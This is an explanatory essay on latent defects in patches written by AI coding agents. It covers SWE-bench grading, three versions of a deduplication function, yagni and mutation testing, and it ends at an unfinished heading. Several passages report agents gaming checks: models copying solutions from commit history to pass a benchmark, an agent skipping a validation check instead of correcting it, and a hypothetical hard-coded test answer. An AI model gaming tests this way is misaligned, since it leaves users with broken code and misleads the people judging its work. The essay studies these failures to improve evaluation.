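# Latent defects in AI-written code: testing whether a patch survives larger inputs and later edits

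## Latent defects and how agent patches are checked today

A latent defect is a fault in a program that current checks miss but that a plausible later input or code change would reveal. Programmers have always left such faults behind, and now AI models that write code changes on their own can too. An agent is an AI model that reads a code repository, edits files and runs commands to finish a programming task. The set of edits it submits is a patch. The recipient usually judges the patch by running the project's test suite, a collection of short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. If every test passes, the patch looks ready to merge. But the suite tests the code only as it stands that day, and the code may run for years afterwards on inputs nobody tried and alongside edits nobody planned.

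*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent defect in pytest, a popular tool for running Python tests. A human contributor changed how pytest recognises a virtual environment, a folder holding one project's own Python and libraries, so that it looked for Python's standard marker file. The change passed its tests and a review. But environments made with the package manager conda did not contain the marker, so pytest started collecting test files from inside installed packages. Users were reporting the problem by day 23, and developers merged a repair on day 25.

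### How SWE-bench judges a patch

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for grading patches that AI models write. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes that others can review before they go in) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's test files. The edits to test files became the tests for each task, and the remaining edits became the reference patch, the developers' own solution.

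Next, Jimenez and colleagues ran the tests before and after applying the reference patch and recorded how each result changed. A test that failed before and passed after is a fail-to-pass test, which shows whether the issue is resolved. A test that passed both times is a pass-to-pass test, which catches regressions, where behaviour that worked before a change fails after it. They dropped every task that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install and run, which left 2,294 tasks.

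The model under evaluation receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The grading program then restores the original repository, installs it, adds the developers' tests, applies the model's patch and runs the test files. The patch resolves the task only if the log shows a pass for every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test, so a missing test counts as a failure. Under the protocol that *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) follows, a partial fix or a fix that breaks something else scores the same as no valid patch. The share of tasks that a model resolves is its resolve rate.

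The median task in Jimenez and colleagues' collection has a reference patch of about 15 lines in a codebase of about 400,000 lines, with one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. So often only one test checks whether a model has fixed the issue.

Testers call whatever determines the correct output the oracle. In SWE-bench, the oracle consists of the expected results that the developers wrote into their tests and the record of which tests the reference patch passed. It can't show whether a patch handles any other input correctly. Researchers in automatic program repair therefore call a patch "plausible" if it passes all the available tests, whether or not it is correct.

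Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, give an example from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The developers corrected the check, but an agent named CodeStory made SymPy skip it whenever evaluation was off. CodeStory's patch removed the false error and passed the tests, but it also let users create points with imaginary coordinates. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When Wang and colleagues ran all the others too, 7.8% of the plausible patches in their sample failed.

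Tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all of which human engineers had screened. It chose tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue text never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, calls this a specification-oracle gap. When Ding removed one such unstated name from the reference solution, the tests that depended on it stopped compiling in 126 of 128 cases. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark that the company had recommended as a replacement. Some of the benchmark's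 tests were too strict, and others were so shallow that incomplete solutions passed.

Two benchmarks from late 2026 check more than this. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), open-source maintainers wrote criteria for whether they would accept a patch into their own projects. Some of these criteria cover "thoroughness", which means meeting requirements that the task doesn't state but that an agent can infer from the instructions and the code. For instance, if the task reports a bug in one place and a sibling piece of code has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Cognition's reviewers also kept finding subtle edge cases in the developers' own solutions, and the reference solution now differs from the original pull request in 80% of the tasks. A reference patch is therefore useful for comparison but may itself be wrong. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested its graders. For nearly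 half of its 100 tasks, the grader also had to correctly classify a set of control patches, including lazy and adversarial ones. This makes it harder for a bad patch to pass, but both benchmarks still grade the code as it stands when submitted.

### One function in three versions

A small task shows what can go wrong later. Suppose the issue text is "Write a function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the order of first appearance." Today's test suite has one test, which checks that `[3, 3, 1]` gives `[3, 1]`. Here are three patches.

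```python
# Version A: compare each item with the last one kept
def unique(items):
    kept = []
    for item in items:
        if not kept or item != kept[-1]:
            kept.append(item)
    return kept

# Version B: look through everything kept so far
def unique(items):
    kept = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in kept:
            kept.append(item)
    return kept

# Version C: let a dictionary do the work
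def unique(items):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))
```

All three pass, so all three are plausible patches, and a grader with only this test would give them the same score.

Version A removes a duplicate only when the two equal values are adjacent. Given `[3, 1, 3]`, it wrongly returns `[3, 1, 3]`.

Version B returns the right answer for that list, and for any other list of ordinary values, but slowly. For each item, it may have to look through the whole output so far. If all *n* items differ, it makes 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1) = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. A thousand items need about half a million comparisons, which nobody will notice. A million items need about 500 billion, and at fifty million comparisons a second the function would run for nearly three hours. The running time depends on how many *different* items there are, so a million entries drawn from ten values cause no trouble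 because the output stays short.

Version C uses a Python dictionary, which stores each key once and keeps keys in the order they were added. It handles a million numbers in well under a second. However, Python stores each key using a hash, a number it computes from the key's value, and some types of value, including lists and dictionaries, have no hash. If the items are dictionaries, such as customer records, Version C stops with an error.

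| | `[3, 3, 1]` (today's test) | `[3, 1, 3]` | a million different numbers | a list of dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | right | wrong | right | misses repeats that are not adjacent |
| Version B | right | right | right, after hours | right |
| Version C | right | right | right | error |

### What makes a defect latent

Dependability engineers have long distinguished a fault, which is a flaw, from a failure, which is misbehaviour that a user can see. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists faults, errors and failures as distinct threats. Course slides from the Hasso Plattner Institute, HPI (2014), call a fault active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise. "Dormant" describes Version A well enough but fits Version B badly, because B has no wrong line that has yet to run, only a method that stops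 being good enough at some input size. A definition that covers all three versions has to mention both what people check today and what may happen later.

Let *T* be the set of today's checks and *F* a set of plausible later changes, which may be new inputs, new environments or edits to the code. A patch has a latent defect relative to *T* and *F* if it passes every check in *T* but misbehaves after some change in *F*, and a sound patch for the same task, written from the same information, would have passed *T* and survived that change.

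The definition is deliberately relative to the test suite and to *F*. Adding `[3, 1, 3]` to the test suite makes Version A fail, so its fault is no longer latent, even though the code hasn't changed. If the function will only ever be used for a menu of twenty entries, long lists drop out of *F* and Version B is fine as it is. Developers can reasonably disagree about which changes belong in *F*, and a claim that a patch is brittle means little until someone specifies the changes.

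The condition about a sound patch prevents a patch from being blamed for a change in requirements. Suppose the team decides next year that the function should keep the *last* appearance of each item. All three versions would fail a test for that rule, as would any other faithful answer to the original task, so the failure comes from the change. The failure on customer records does count against Version C, because Version B handles them and its author had no more information than C's. The words "from the same information" matter because, with hindsight, one can always write a patch that suits whatever came next.

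Patel and colleagues apply much the same idea using executable tests. They searched project histories for pairs of pull requests in which the second repairs a defect that the first introduced. A pair counted only if the second pull request's tests failed on the code as the first had left it and passed after the repair. They excluded pairs in which the second pull request mainly added a feature, reorganised the code or simply undid the first. These exclusions come close to requiring that the fault lie in the patch itself rather than in the change it was meant to make. Their benchmark contains 212 pairs, with a median gap of 88 days between the two pull requests. They acknowledge that the method can find only defects that somebody eventually noticed and fixed.

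Versions A, B and C stand for three different kinds of latent defect, and each kind needs a different sort of test.

Version A already contains an unseen fault, since `[3, 1, 3]` is a legal input today. The pytest case belongs here too, because conda was already in wide use on the day of the merge and no check covered it. Patel and colleagues describe a task that changed the order of steps when a library builds a class. At one of these steps, users often supplied a generator, a Python object that yields its values only once. The new order read it twice, and the second reading came back empty. The repair took one line, but all eleven models that attempted the task missed the problem. The instructions for auditing test suites in *TestJack* (2026) list other ways wrong code can pass existing tests, including hard-coded examples, bad handling of boundaries, and a change made in only one of several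 similar code paths. Better tests could catch all of these defects on the day of the patch.

As its input grows, Version B will eventually take too much time or memory. Comparing outputs on short lists won't reveal this, no matter how many lists the tester tries. The tester has to run Version B on a large input and measure time or memory, and has to decide how large that input needs to be.

Version C is correct and fast for everything the program passes to it today, but it fails when someone edits a different file so that the function receives records instead of numbers. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) contains a real example. An agent had to make a module named CronTab work under Python 3. Its patch and the developers' patch both passed the tests for that task and for the next one. Later the agent had to make the module accept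 "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays. It succeeded when it started from the developers' code, which serves as the sound patch here. When it started from its own earlier code, it failed 8 of 10 tests, because names that the developers' patch had defined for the whole module did not exist in the agent's version.

Version B would handle the customer records that break Version C, but it would fail on the million numbers that Version C can handle. Choosing between them is partly a guess about which input will arrive first. A more careful programmer could guard against both by using hashes for the items that have them and scanning the list for the rest, but someone would then have to maintain a longer function.

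### Technical debt and cheating

Technical debt is the usual name for shortcuts or clumsy structure that make later work on a program harder. It adds work for developers, whereas a latent defect produces wrong, missing or hopelessly late results. If an agent pastes a correct copy of a function into five files, the program works correctly, but the next developer to change that function has to edit all five. This duplication is technical debt, and it becomes a defect if the developer edits only four.

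Real patches can contain both a latent defect and technical debt. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes an agent's compiler patch that deleted part of a programming interface that the written requirements called for. The tests still passed because a fallback elsewhere caught the resulting error. The deletion is a latent defect because it already breaks a requirement and no test shows it. It also obstructs planned extensions to the compiler, which makes it technical debt.

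Whether a patch counts as cheating depends on how the agent got it to pass the test. An agent could write a function that returns `[3, 1]` whenever it receives `[3, 3, 1]` and returns any other list unchanged. That function would pass today's test and fail on `[3, 1, 3]` exactly as Version A does, but Version A is an honest attempt with a mistake in it. It is often impossible to distinguish the two from behaviour alone, and someone who only wants to know whether the code will keep working may not need to.

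Cheating does not always leave a defect in the code. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied the correct solution from a project's commit history, the stored record of its past changes. The copied code was as sound as the developers' own. Defects can also occur without cheating. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) reports defects that its tests found in agent-written compilers, with no evidence that the agent had gamed its checks.

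## Which future changes should count against a patch

Any program fails under some change. Version C of `unique` would break if a future Python stopped keeping dictionary keys in order, and all three versions would break if it removed the `def` keyword. Nobody would blame the programmer for either failure. The definition of a latent defect doesn't specify which changes to consider, and whoever chooses them is guessing which changes will happen.

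The argument for making that guess has three premises:

1. Software will change after the patch goes in.
2. Developers can foresee some of the changes.
3. A patch that fails under those changes costs more later than a better patch would have cost at the start.

If all three hold, whoever evaluates patches should test them against foreseeable changes as well as against today's tests.

### Will the code change?

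Meir Lehman, who began studying software development at IBM in 1969, stated the first premise as a law. In the 1978 version, which Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013) cite in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*, a program in use "undergoes continuing change or becomes progressively less useful". Lehman first based this and two other laws on a single system, IBM's OS/360, and researchers still argue about how far the laws hold. In *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project*, Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues (2013) found that some of them may not fit glibc, a widely used C library with a long recorded history.

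Lehman later narrowed the laws to programs that take part in some human activity, which have to change because the activity does. A program with a complete, fixed specification is either right or wrong, and has no such need to change. `unique` is one of these, because nobody will revise what it means to remove duplicates and keep the order. According to *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a summary of Lehman's 1980 paper, Lehman thought developers could always divide a changing system until every part had a fixed specification. But the system around `unique` will keep changing and pass it new inputs, so versions B and C can both fail without anyone editing the function.

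Direct counts of code changes are more useful here than laws of software evolution. Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia (2021), in *Software evolution*, tracked when individual lines of code appeared and disappeared in 89 repositories. The median line lasted about 2.4 years, and developers were more likely to change or delete young lines than old ones, so a patch is most likely to be edited while it is new. Single functions change fairly little, though. *On Tracking Java Methods with Git Mechanisms* (2020) reports that in the median project, about 15% of methods (Java's term for functions) had not changed since they were created. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) reports averages of 1.6 to 3.7 revisions per method in the five projects with the most methods. It is safe to assume that a whole program will change. For the few functions in a typical patch, these counts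 suggest a handful of edits, plus changes in the code that calls them.

### Can anyone foresee the changes?

Software design has a long tradition of planning for likely changes. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) proposed that designers list the decisions most likely to change and hide each one inside its own module, a separately written part of the program. His example was a small indexing program that takes lines of text, rotates each line so that every word comes first in turn, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. Parnas compared a design that had a module for each processing step with one that had a module for each decision worth hiding. He then listed five likely changes, one of them needed if a large job did not fit in memory. Changing how the program stores its lines meant changing every module in the first design but only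 one in the second.

Parnas (1979) also cautioned that engineers have no technique for designing for changes that nobody anticipated. A watchmaker can easily print the days in another language but would need a long redesign for a ten-day week. He also advised designers to distinguish generality, where a program handles many situations unchanged, from flexibility, where someone can easily alter it to handle them. Generality usually makes the program slower or bigger, while flexibility takes extra design work, which is worth doing only if the designer expects it to save at least as much work later.

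Scenario-based analysis turned listing likely changes into a procedure. Its best-known early form is SAAM, the Software Architecture Analysis Method. In a later variant, ALMA (Architecture-Level Modifiability Analysis), analysts set a goal, describe the system's architecture, collect change scenarios, work out which components each scenario would affect, and interpret the result. A change scenario is a one-sentence description of something the system may later have to do, such as accept a new code system. To collect scenarios, the analysts interview stakeholders and prompt them with kinds of change that have proved difficult elsewhere, such as changes that need another department's agreement. The stakeholders also judge how likely each scenario is, and the analysts drop the unlikely ones.

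What happens next depends on the goal. To find risks, the analysts multiply each scenario's probability by its cost and look for products that are too high. To forecast maintenance costs, they average the products:

average cost = (*p*₁*C*₁ + *p*₂*C*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*C*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that change *i* happens and *C*ᵢ is the cost of carrying it out. If nobody can estimate the probabilities, the analysts treat all the scenarios as equally likely.

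ALMA's developers are among the few forecasters of software change who have checked their own predictions. In *How Well can we Predict Changes at Architecture Design Time?*, Lassing, Rijsenbrij and van Vliet revisited a large Dutch customs system that they had analysed in 1999, when they collected 13 change scenarios for it. Over the next year and a half, the system's owners filed 117 change requests. Lassing and colleagues set aside 61 that reported implementation bugs and found that they had foreseen 5 of the remaining 56. They had foreseen 2 of the 11 that their method classed as complex, and had wrongly expected one of those 2 to be easy. Nine of the 13 scenarios had not happened in that time.

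The effort required was also hard to predict. ALMA identified only 9 of the 20 requests that an experienced developer on the project rated as complex. The period was short, and the team recorded changes to its technical infrastructure elsewhere, so ALMA might do better against a longer and more complete record. Even so, a grader who had tested the system against that list would have missed nine-tenths of the change requests that arrived.

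Kinds of change seem easier to foresee than particular changes. At least three of the 11 complex requests were about size. Some customs declarations raised thousands of queries, which a staff member had to close one at a time. Large declarations needed several people working on them at once, but almost every component was built for one person. Some tax statements were too long to send on paper. Someone could have asked what happens when a declaration is a hundred times longer without predicting any of these requests, and Parnas had already listed input size among the usual ways versions of a program differ. The pattern is easier to spot afterwards. Still, predicting that inputs will grow is much safer than predicting that customs will want to close queries in groups, and a test of Version B needs only the first prediction.

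### "You aren't gonna need it"

Many programmers would reject the third premise, citing the slogan "you aren't gonna need it", or yagni, from a style of development called Extreme Programming. *Yagni* (Fowler, 2015) explains the slogan with an imaginary insurer that has to price storm risks now and expects to price piracy risks in six months. If the team builds piracy pricing straight away and piracy ends before then, the work is wasted. Even if piracy continues, the team has delayed its storm insurance and lost two months of revenue from it. Until piracy insurance goes on sale, the unused code makes every other change slower. By then, the team may also have learned enough to see that it built the feature wrongly.

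Fowler estimates that a feature built ahead of time has at least a two-thirds chance of being unnecessary. The figure comes from work at Microsoft, where only a third of carefully analysed features improved the measures they were aimed at. That is decent evidence about product features but weak evidence about how often lists get longer. Fowler nevertheless applies the rule against building ahead to small things too, including abstractions that a programmer adds in an hour, expecting to need them later.

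*The Cost YAGNI Was Never About* argues that the objection holds even when agents produce code almost for free. Kent Beck, whose remark to a colleague gave rise to the slogan, had a model write most of the essay as a lesson for other models. It argues that early structure commits a project before anyone knows what the project needs, and brings costs forward while delaying revenue. Neither problem depends on the price of writing code. Beck answers the complaint that adding the structure later will be expensive by pointing out that this is a prediction, but the belief that it will be cheap is also a prediction.

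Agents may be especially prone to writing unnecessary code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) has a category for "overengineered" patches, which includes unrequested options, needless layers and infrastructure for extensions nobody asked for. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), five models were repeatedly asked to tidy up 60 codebases. All five kept editing when the code needed no further changes, and they often reversed their own decisions to stop when the user kept asking. If graders rewarded patches for surviving unspecified future changes, agents trained on those grades would probably write more unnecessary code.

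### How much unneeded code agents write

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) measured the problem in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* They took 7,660 patches that had passed their tasks' tests, written by 18 models working through GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Most were for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 932 were for tasks from DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five languages. They split each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. They did the same with the developers' own patches.

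On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and another 13% were documentation. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the patched code, the agents' added tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files. In the average agent patch, 88.7% of the code blocks were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% for developers. Eleven models left less unneeded code than the developers and three left more. On DeepSWE, agents and developers had about the same share of needed code, though most of the extra edits there were code, and models that solved more tasks tended to have a larger share of unneeded code.

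The comparison with developers depends on how needed code blocks are identified. Goel and colleagues also tried a stricter check, which counted a block as needed if it changed behaviour in the same way as the developers' patch, even when no test detected the change. Under that rule the agents went from 2.3 percentage points ahead of the developers to 4.5 behind. The rule favours developers because it uses their own patch as the reference. But relying on tests alone is also a poor method, since it classed a third of all the developers' code blocks as unneeded.

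About 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch were not needed to pass the tests. When Goel and colleagues ran extra inputs through these blocks, 89% of the blocks changed what the program did, for instance by raising or suppressing an error. Some of these may be sensible precautions and others new bugs. For example, the longer version of `unique` uses hashes where it can and scans the list for everything else. If `[3, 3, 1]` were the only test, the scanning code would count as unneeded, even though the program needs it to handle customer records.

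Goel and colleagues tried trimming the patches by removing every block that wasn't needed to pass the agent's own tests and the repository's existing tests. This removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks removed were needed, and 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved their tasks. Most of the wrongly removed blocks handled behaviour that neither set of tests exercised, so cutting code back to what current tests require can easily create latent defects.

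### Testing for a change without building for it

The yagni ("you aren't gonna need it") argument is about what programmers should build, and a grader can test a patch on a million numbers without asking anyone to build anything. If a simple patch passes, the test has added no work for its author. The project can also keep the check as a hardening test, which passes now and would fail on some faulty later revision.

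Fowler also exempts from the rule any work that makes code easier to change and any preparation that adds no complexity. Version C falls under the second exemption because it handles a million numbers and is shorter than Version B, so a programmer who chooses it has not built anything speculative. Fowler's example of a preparation that takes little work is keeping error messages in one table so that someone can translate them later.

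Yagni justifies a tighter definition of a latent defect. A failure under a future change should count against a patch only if a sound patch of about the same complexity would have survived. Otherwise the grader is asking for speculative code. Version B's slowness counts against it because Version C is about as complex and avoids the problem. A patch should not be penalized for failing to handle a ten-day week, since supporting one would require a more complex patch.

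The third premise also needs to distinguish the work of repairing a defect from the harm the defect does before it is repaired. Replacing the body of `unique` takes a minute, now or in two years, because the rest of the program depends only on its name and what it returns. Hiding a decision in a module, as Parnas recommended, makes the later repair easy. Most of the harm comes from the failure itself, when an overnight job hasn't finished by morning and someone has to spend time finding out why. For the customs system's rule of one person per declaration, the repair was the larger burden because it affected almost every component.

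### Where the list of changes comes from

A grader can take foreseeable changes from the written specification, the project's later history, data from the running program, or lists that people or models write, but each source is incomplete.

The specification is the fairest source of future changes to test against, because the patch's author could read it. But Lassing and colleagues found that half of the 56 change requests for the customs system arose because the specification had been wrong or incomplete. It explicitly required one person per declaration, so testing against it would have confirmed an assumption that later failed.

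A project's later history shows which changes really happened and how often. *The Good, the Bad, and the Monstrous* (2024), a study of 774,051 Java methods, uses the number of revisions, the size of the changes, the lines added and the characters edited to measure how prone a method is to change. But a change looks obvious once it has happened, and an equally likely change that never happened does not appear in the record. History also favours the developers' patch, because later developers built on that code and wrote their tests around its names. This may partly explain the CronTab failure, where later tests relied on names that only the developers' version defined. One safeguard is to have someone who has not seen the later history judge whether each change was foreseeable from the issue and the repository as they stood at the time. A model is a poor choice of judge if its training data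 included the project's later versions.

Data from the running program is the best guide to growth. If the longest list passed to `unique` has doubled every six months and now holds 60,000 items, it will reach a million in about two years at that rate. But new software has no such data, and data from existing software may leave out customers who left because their files were too big. List lengths also can't be used to predict whether next year's lists will contain dictionaries.

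People can imagine changes that don't appear in past data, but their own work limits what they think of. Lassing and colleagues interviewed mostly developers and missed changes in customs rules that a domain expert might have raised. *Scenario-based Evolvability Analysis of Service-oriented Systems* describes group sessions that also include operators and end users. Parnas warned, however, that users overstate what they need.

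A model can list a hundred possible changes in a minute, and will probably do so even if fewer are worth testing. Restricting what the model sees helps. When Goel and colleagues had a model write extra inputs for unneeded blocks, they showed it the issue and the code in question but not the task's tests or the developers' patch, so it couldn't work backwards from the answer.

### Weighting the changes

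No simple version of `unique` survives both a million numbers and a list of dictionaries, so a grader who accepts both changes has to weigh them. Suppose a team estimates that, over the life of the code, the probability of it having to handle long lists is 0.3 and the probability of it having to handle unhashable items, such as dictionaries, is 0.05. Suppose also that either failure would take, say, 10 hours of work. The expected loss, probability times hours, is 0.3 × 10 = 3 hours for Version B, which fails on long lists, and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 hours for Version C, which fails on unhashable items, so this team should prefer C.

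Another team handles short lists of customer records and would swap the two probabilities.

| | Long lists | Unhashable items | Expected loss, Version B | Expected loss, Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 0.3 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Second team | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 |

The code is the same in both rows, but the ranking is reversed. Version A does badly for either team because nearly any real list will eventually expose its fault.

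The size of each loss matters as much as its probability. Suppose the first team would notice a slow job within the hour and replace the function, for a loss of 1, while a crash would still mean a loss of 10. With the same probabilities, Version B's expected loss falls to 0.3, which is now lower than Version C's.

The same calculation can account for the yagni objection to the longer version that handles both cases. That version's expected loss from these two changes is close to zero, but someone has to read and maintain the extra lines. For either team in the table, it is worth having only if the loss from that extra work is below 0.5, the expected loss of the better simple version. XP123's *Speculative Generality* describes both adding the generality now and leaving it out as bets on whether the change will come.

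Lassing and colleagues' forecasts turned out poorly, so a probability of 0.3 is best read as a rough estimate. The first team doesn't need an exact figure, though. Its two probabilities differ by a factor of six, so with equal costs Version C stays ahead unless the team has misjudged their ratio by more than that. If the probabilities were 0.12 and 0.1, the team should report a tie.

Treating all changes as equally likely, as ALMA does when it has no estimates, still requires judgement about how to divide them into scenarios. With one scenario for long lists and one for unhashable items, Versions B and C score the same. Splitting the long lists into "a million numbers" and "a million names" makes Version B look twice as bad. A grader should settle the list of scenarios and their weights before looking at any patch, since afterwards it is easy to find a set that favours either version.

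## Mutation testing and what a surviving mutant shows

All three versions of `unique` pass the test `[3, 3, 1]`, but those passes don't show that the test is weak. Mutation testing measures how weak tests are by planting small faults in a working program, one at a time, and counting how many make a test fail. Richard Lipton proposed the idea as a student in 1971.

Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect faults. It provides only indirect evidence about a patch. If the tests detect most faults of some kind, a patch that passes them is less likely to contain a fault of that kind.

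### Making and killing mutants

The tester first checks that every test passes on the original program. A tool then creates mutants, which are copies of the program that each contain one small deliberate fault. The rules for making these changes are called mutation operators. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes the five that Google uses.

| Operator | Example |
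|---|---|
| Arithmetic operator replacement | `a + b` becomes `a - b` |
| Logical connector replacement | `a and b` becomes `a or b` |
| Relational operator replacement | `a > b` becomes `a >= b` |
| Unary operator insertion | `b` becomes `not b` |
| Statement block removal | a statement disappears |

Next, the tool runs the tests on each mutant. A mutant is killed if at least one test fails and survives if they all pass. A test kills a mutant only if the test runs the changed line, the change alters the program's internal state, and the altered state affects something the test checks.

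Code coverage, the share of lines that run during testing, measures only the first of these conditions. Petrović and colleagues give the example of a function that copies content into a new buffer and returns the buffer. The tests ran every line but never checked the buffer's contents, so they still passed when the line that copied the content was removed.

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. Testers call these equivalent mutants, and *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) gives a more accurate version of the score that leaves them out:

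mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

### Four mutants of Version B

Version B of `unique` keeps an item if it is not already in the list `kept`. Here are four mutants of it, run on its one current test, which expects `[3, 1]`.

| | Change to Version B | Output for `[3, 3, 1]` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | `not in kept` becomes `not in kept[-1:]`, which checks only the last kept item | `[3, 1]` | survives |
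| M2 | `not in` becomes `in` | `[]` | killed |
| M3 | the line that appends the item disappears | `[]` | killed |
| M4 | `in items` becomes `in list(items)` | `[3, 1]` | survives |

The test kills two of the four mutants, for a score of 2/4. M4 loops over a copy of the list, which has the same items in the same order, so it is equivalent to Version B. Without M4, the score is 2/3.

M1's survival shows a real gap in the tests. M1 behaves like Version A, so a test that misses M1 also misses Version A. Suppose the tester adds the input `[3, 1, 3]`, for which the right answer is `[3, 1]`. M1 returns `[3, 1, 3]`, so the new test kills it and the score rises to 3/3.

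The score also depends on which mutants the tool makes. Google's five operators can turn Version B into M2 or M3 but not into M1, and `[3, 3, 1]` kills every mutant they make from Version B. With those operators, today's test suite would get a perfect score even though Version A passes it.

Now suppose the patch under review is Version A, and a mutant compares each item with everything kept so far instead of just the last item. This mutant also survives `[3, 3, 1]`, but here the mutant is right and the patch is wrong. A tester who looks for an input on which they differ will find `[3, 1, 3]` and notice the mistake, but a tool that assumes the patch is correct will write a test that passes only when the output is wrong.

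### What a perfect score misses

With both tests in place, Version B has a perfect score but still takes hours on a million different numbers. Mutation testing normally compares outputs, and B's outputs are right. Petrović and colleagues discuss mutants that remove a cache, which stores earlier results so the program doesn't have to calculate them again. They class such a mutant as equivalent because it returns the same answers, only more slowly. By that reasoning, Version B is an equivalent mutant of Version C whenever the items have hashes.

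Mutation tools can detect extreme slowness. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) used Stryker, which by default counts a mutant as killed if it times out. The timeout catches a mutant stuck in an endless loop, but not Version B, which processes a three-item list almost instantly.

Version C can also get a perfect score without anyone testing it on dictionaries. One mutant of its single line is `return list(items)`, which removes no duplicates. A test on `[3, 3, 1]` kills this mutant but doesn't check how the function handles items that have no hash, such as dictionaries. Mutation operators change existing code, so they are poor at revealing cases that the programmer never considered.

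### The two assumptions

Tests that catch artificial faults are meant to catch real ones too, and DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) gave two reasons to think they would in *Hints on Test Data Selection*.

The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers write programs that are close to correct. If so, most real faults, like mutants, are small departures from a correct program. The coupling effect is the claim that tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. A tester who relies on it can plant one-line faults and ignore the enormous number of possible combinations.

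The case for mutation testing has to rest mostly on the coupling effect. A typical real fault involves more code than a mutant does and rarely matches one exactly, according to work by Gopinath and colleagues. The competent programmer hypothesis also seems less likely to hold for agents, which can write fluent code that takes entirely the wrong approach. For example, CodeStory's patch for SymPy skipped a check that it should have corrected. The main studies of whether mutants resemble real faults all used bugs from human developers, so their figures may not apply to agents.

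### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

The early evidence that mutants resemble real faults came from few programs. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) concluded that generated mutants were similar to real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. But only one of their programs contained real faults, and it had 38 in about 6,000 lines of C. Namin and Kakarla later studied the same program with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between mutants and real faults.

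In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each bug, they separated the fix from any unrelated changes and made two test suites that differed only by the test that exposed the bug. They checked whether this test killed any mutants that the other tests had missed. It did for 73% of the bugs, which they called coupled to mutants.

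Part of that result comes from coverage. Extra tests that ran lines the suite had not run killed an average of 28 more mutants each, as almost any test of untested code would. Extra tests that exposed a bug in lines the suite already ran killed an average of only two more each, and 40% of these tests killed none.

Just and colleagues examined the 95 bugs that were not coupled to any mutant. A stronger or new operator, such as one that swaps two arguments, would have helped with 32 of them. They found no suitable operator for the other 63, and 37 of those came from using the wrong algorithm. In one bug, which resembled Version C's problem with hashes, a programmer had used a type of text object as a dictionary key, although Java does not define how two such objects compare.

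Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) found a similar figure for bugs at Google. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, they took 1,502 high-priority bugs and generated almost 400,000 mutants in the lines that the fixes touched. For 70% of the bugs, at least one mutant survived the old tests but failed the tests added with the fix. The researchers conclude that showing such a mutant to the original programmer could have prevented the bug. That is optimistic, because the programmer would still have had to take the mutant seriously and choose an input that exposed the bug. The researchers also conclude that mutation testing can help check whether a programmer has implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether it is the right algorithm.

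*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* used a stricter measure and found a lower figure. It compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults by how many tests failed on each and why they failed. Only 51% of the faults had a strongly coupled mutant, and about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault.

### The dispute over test suite size

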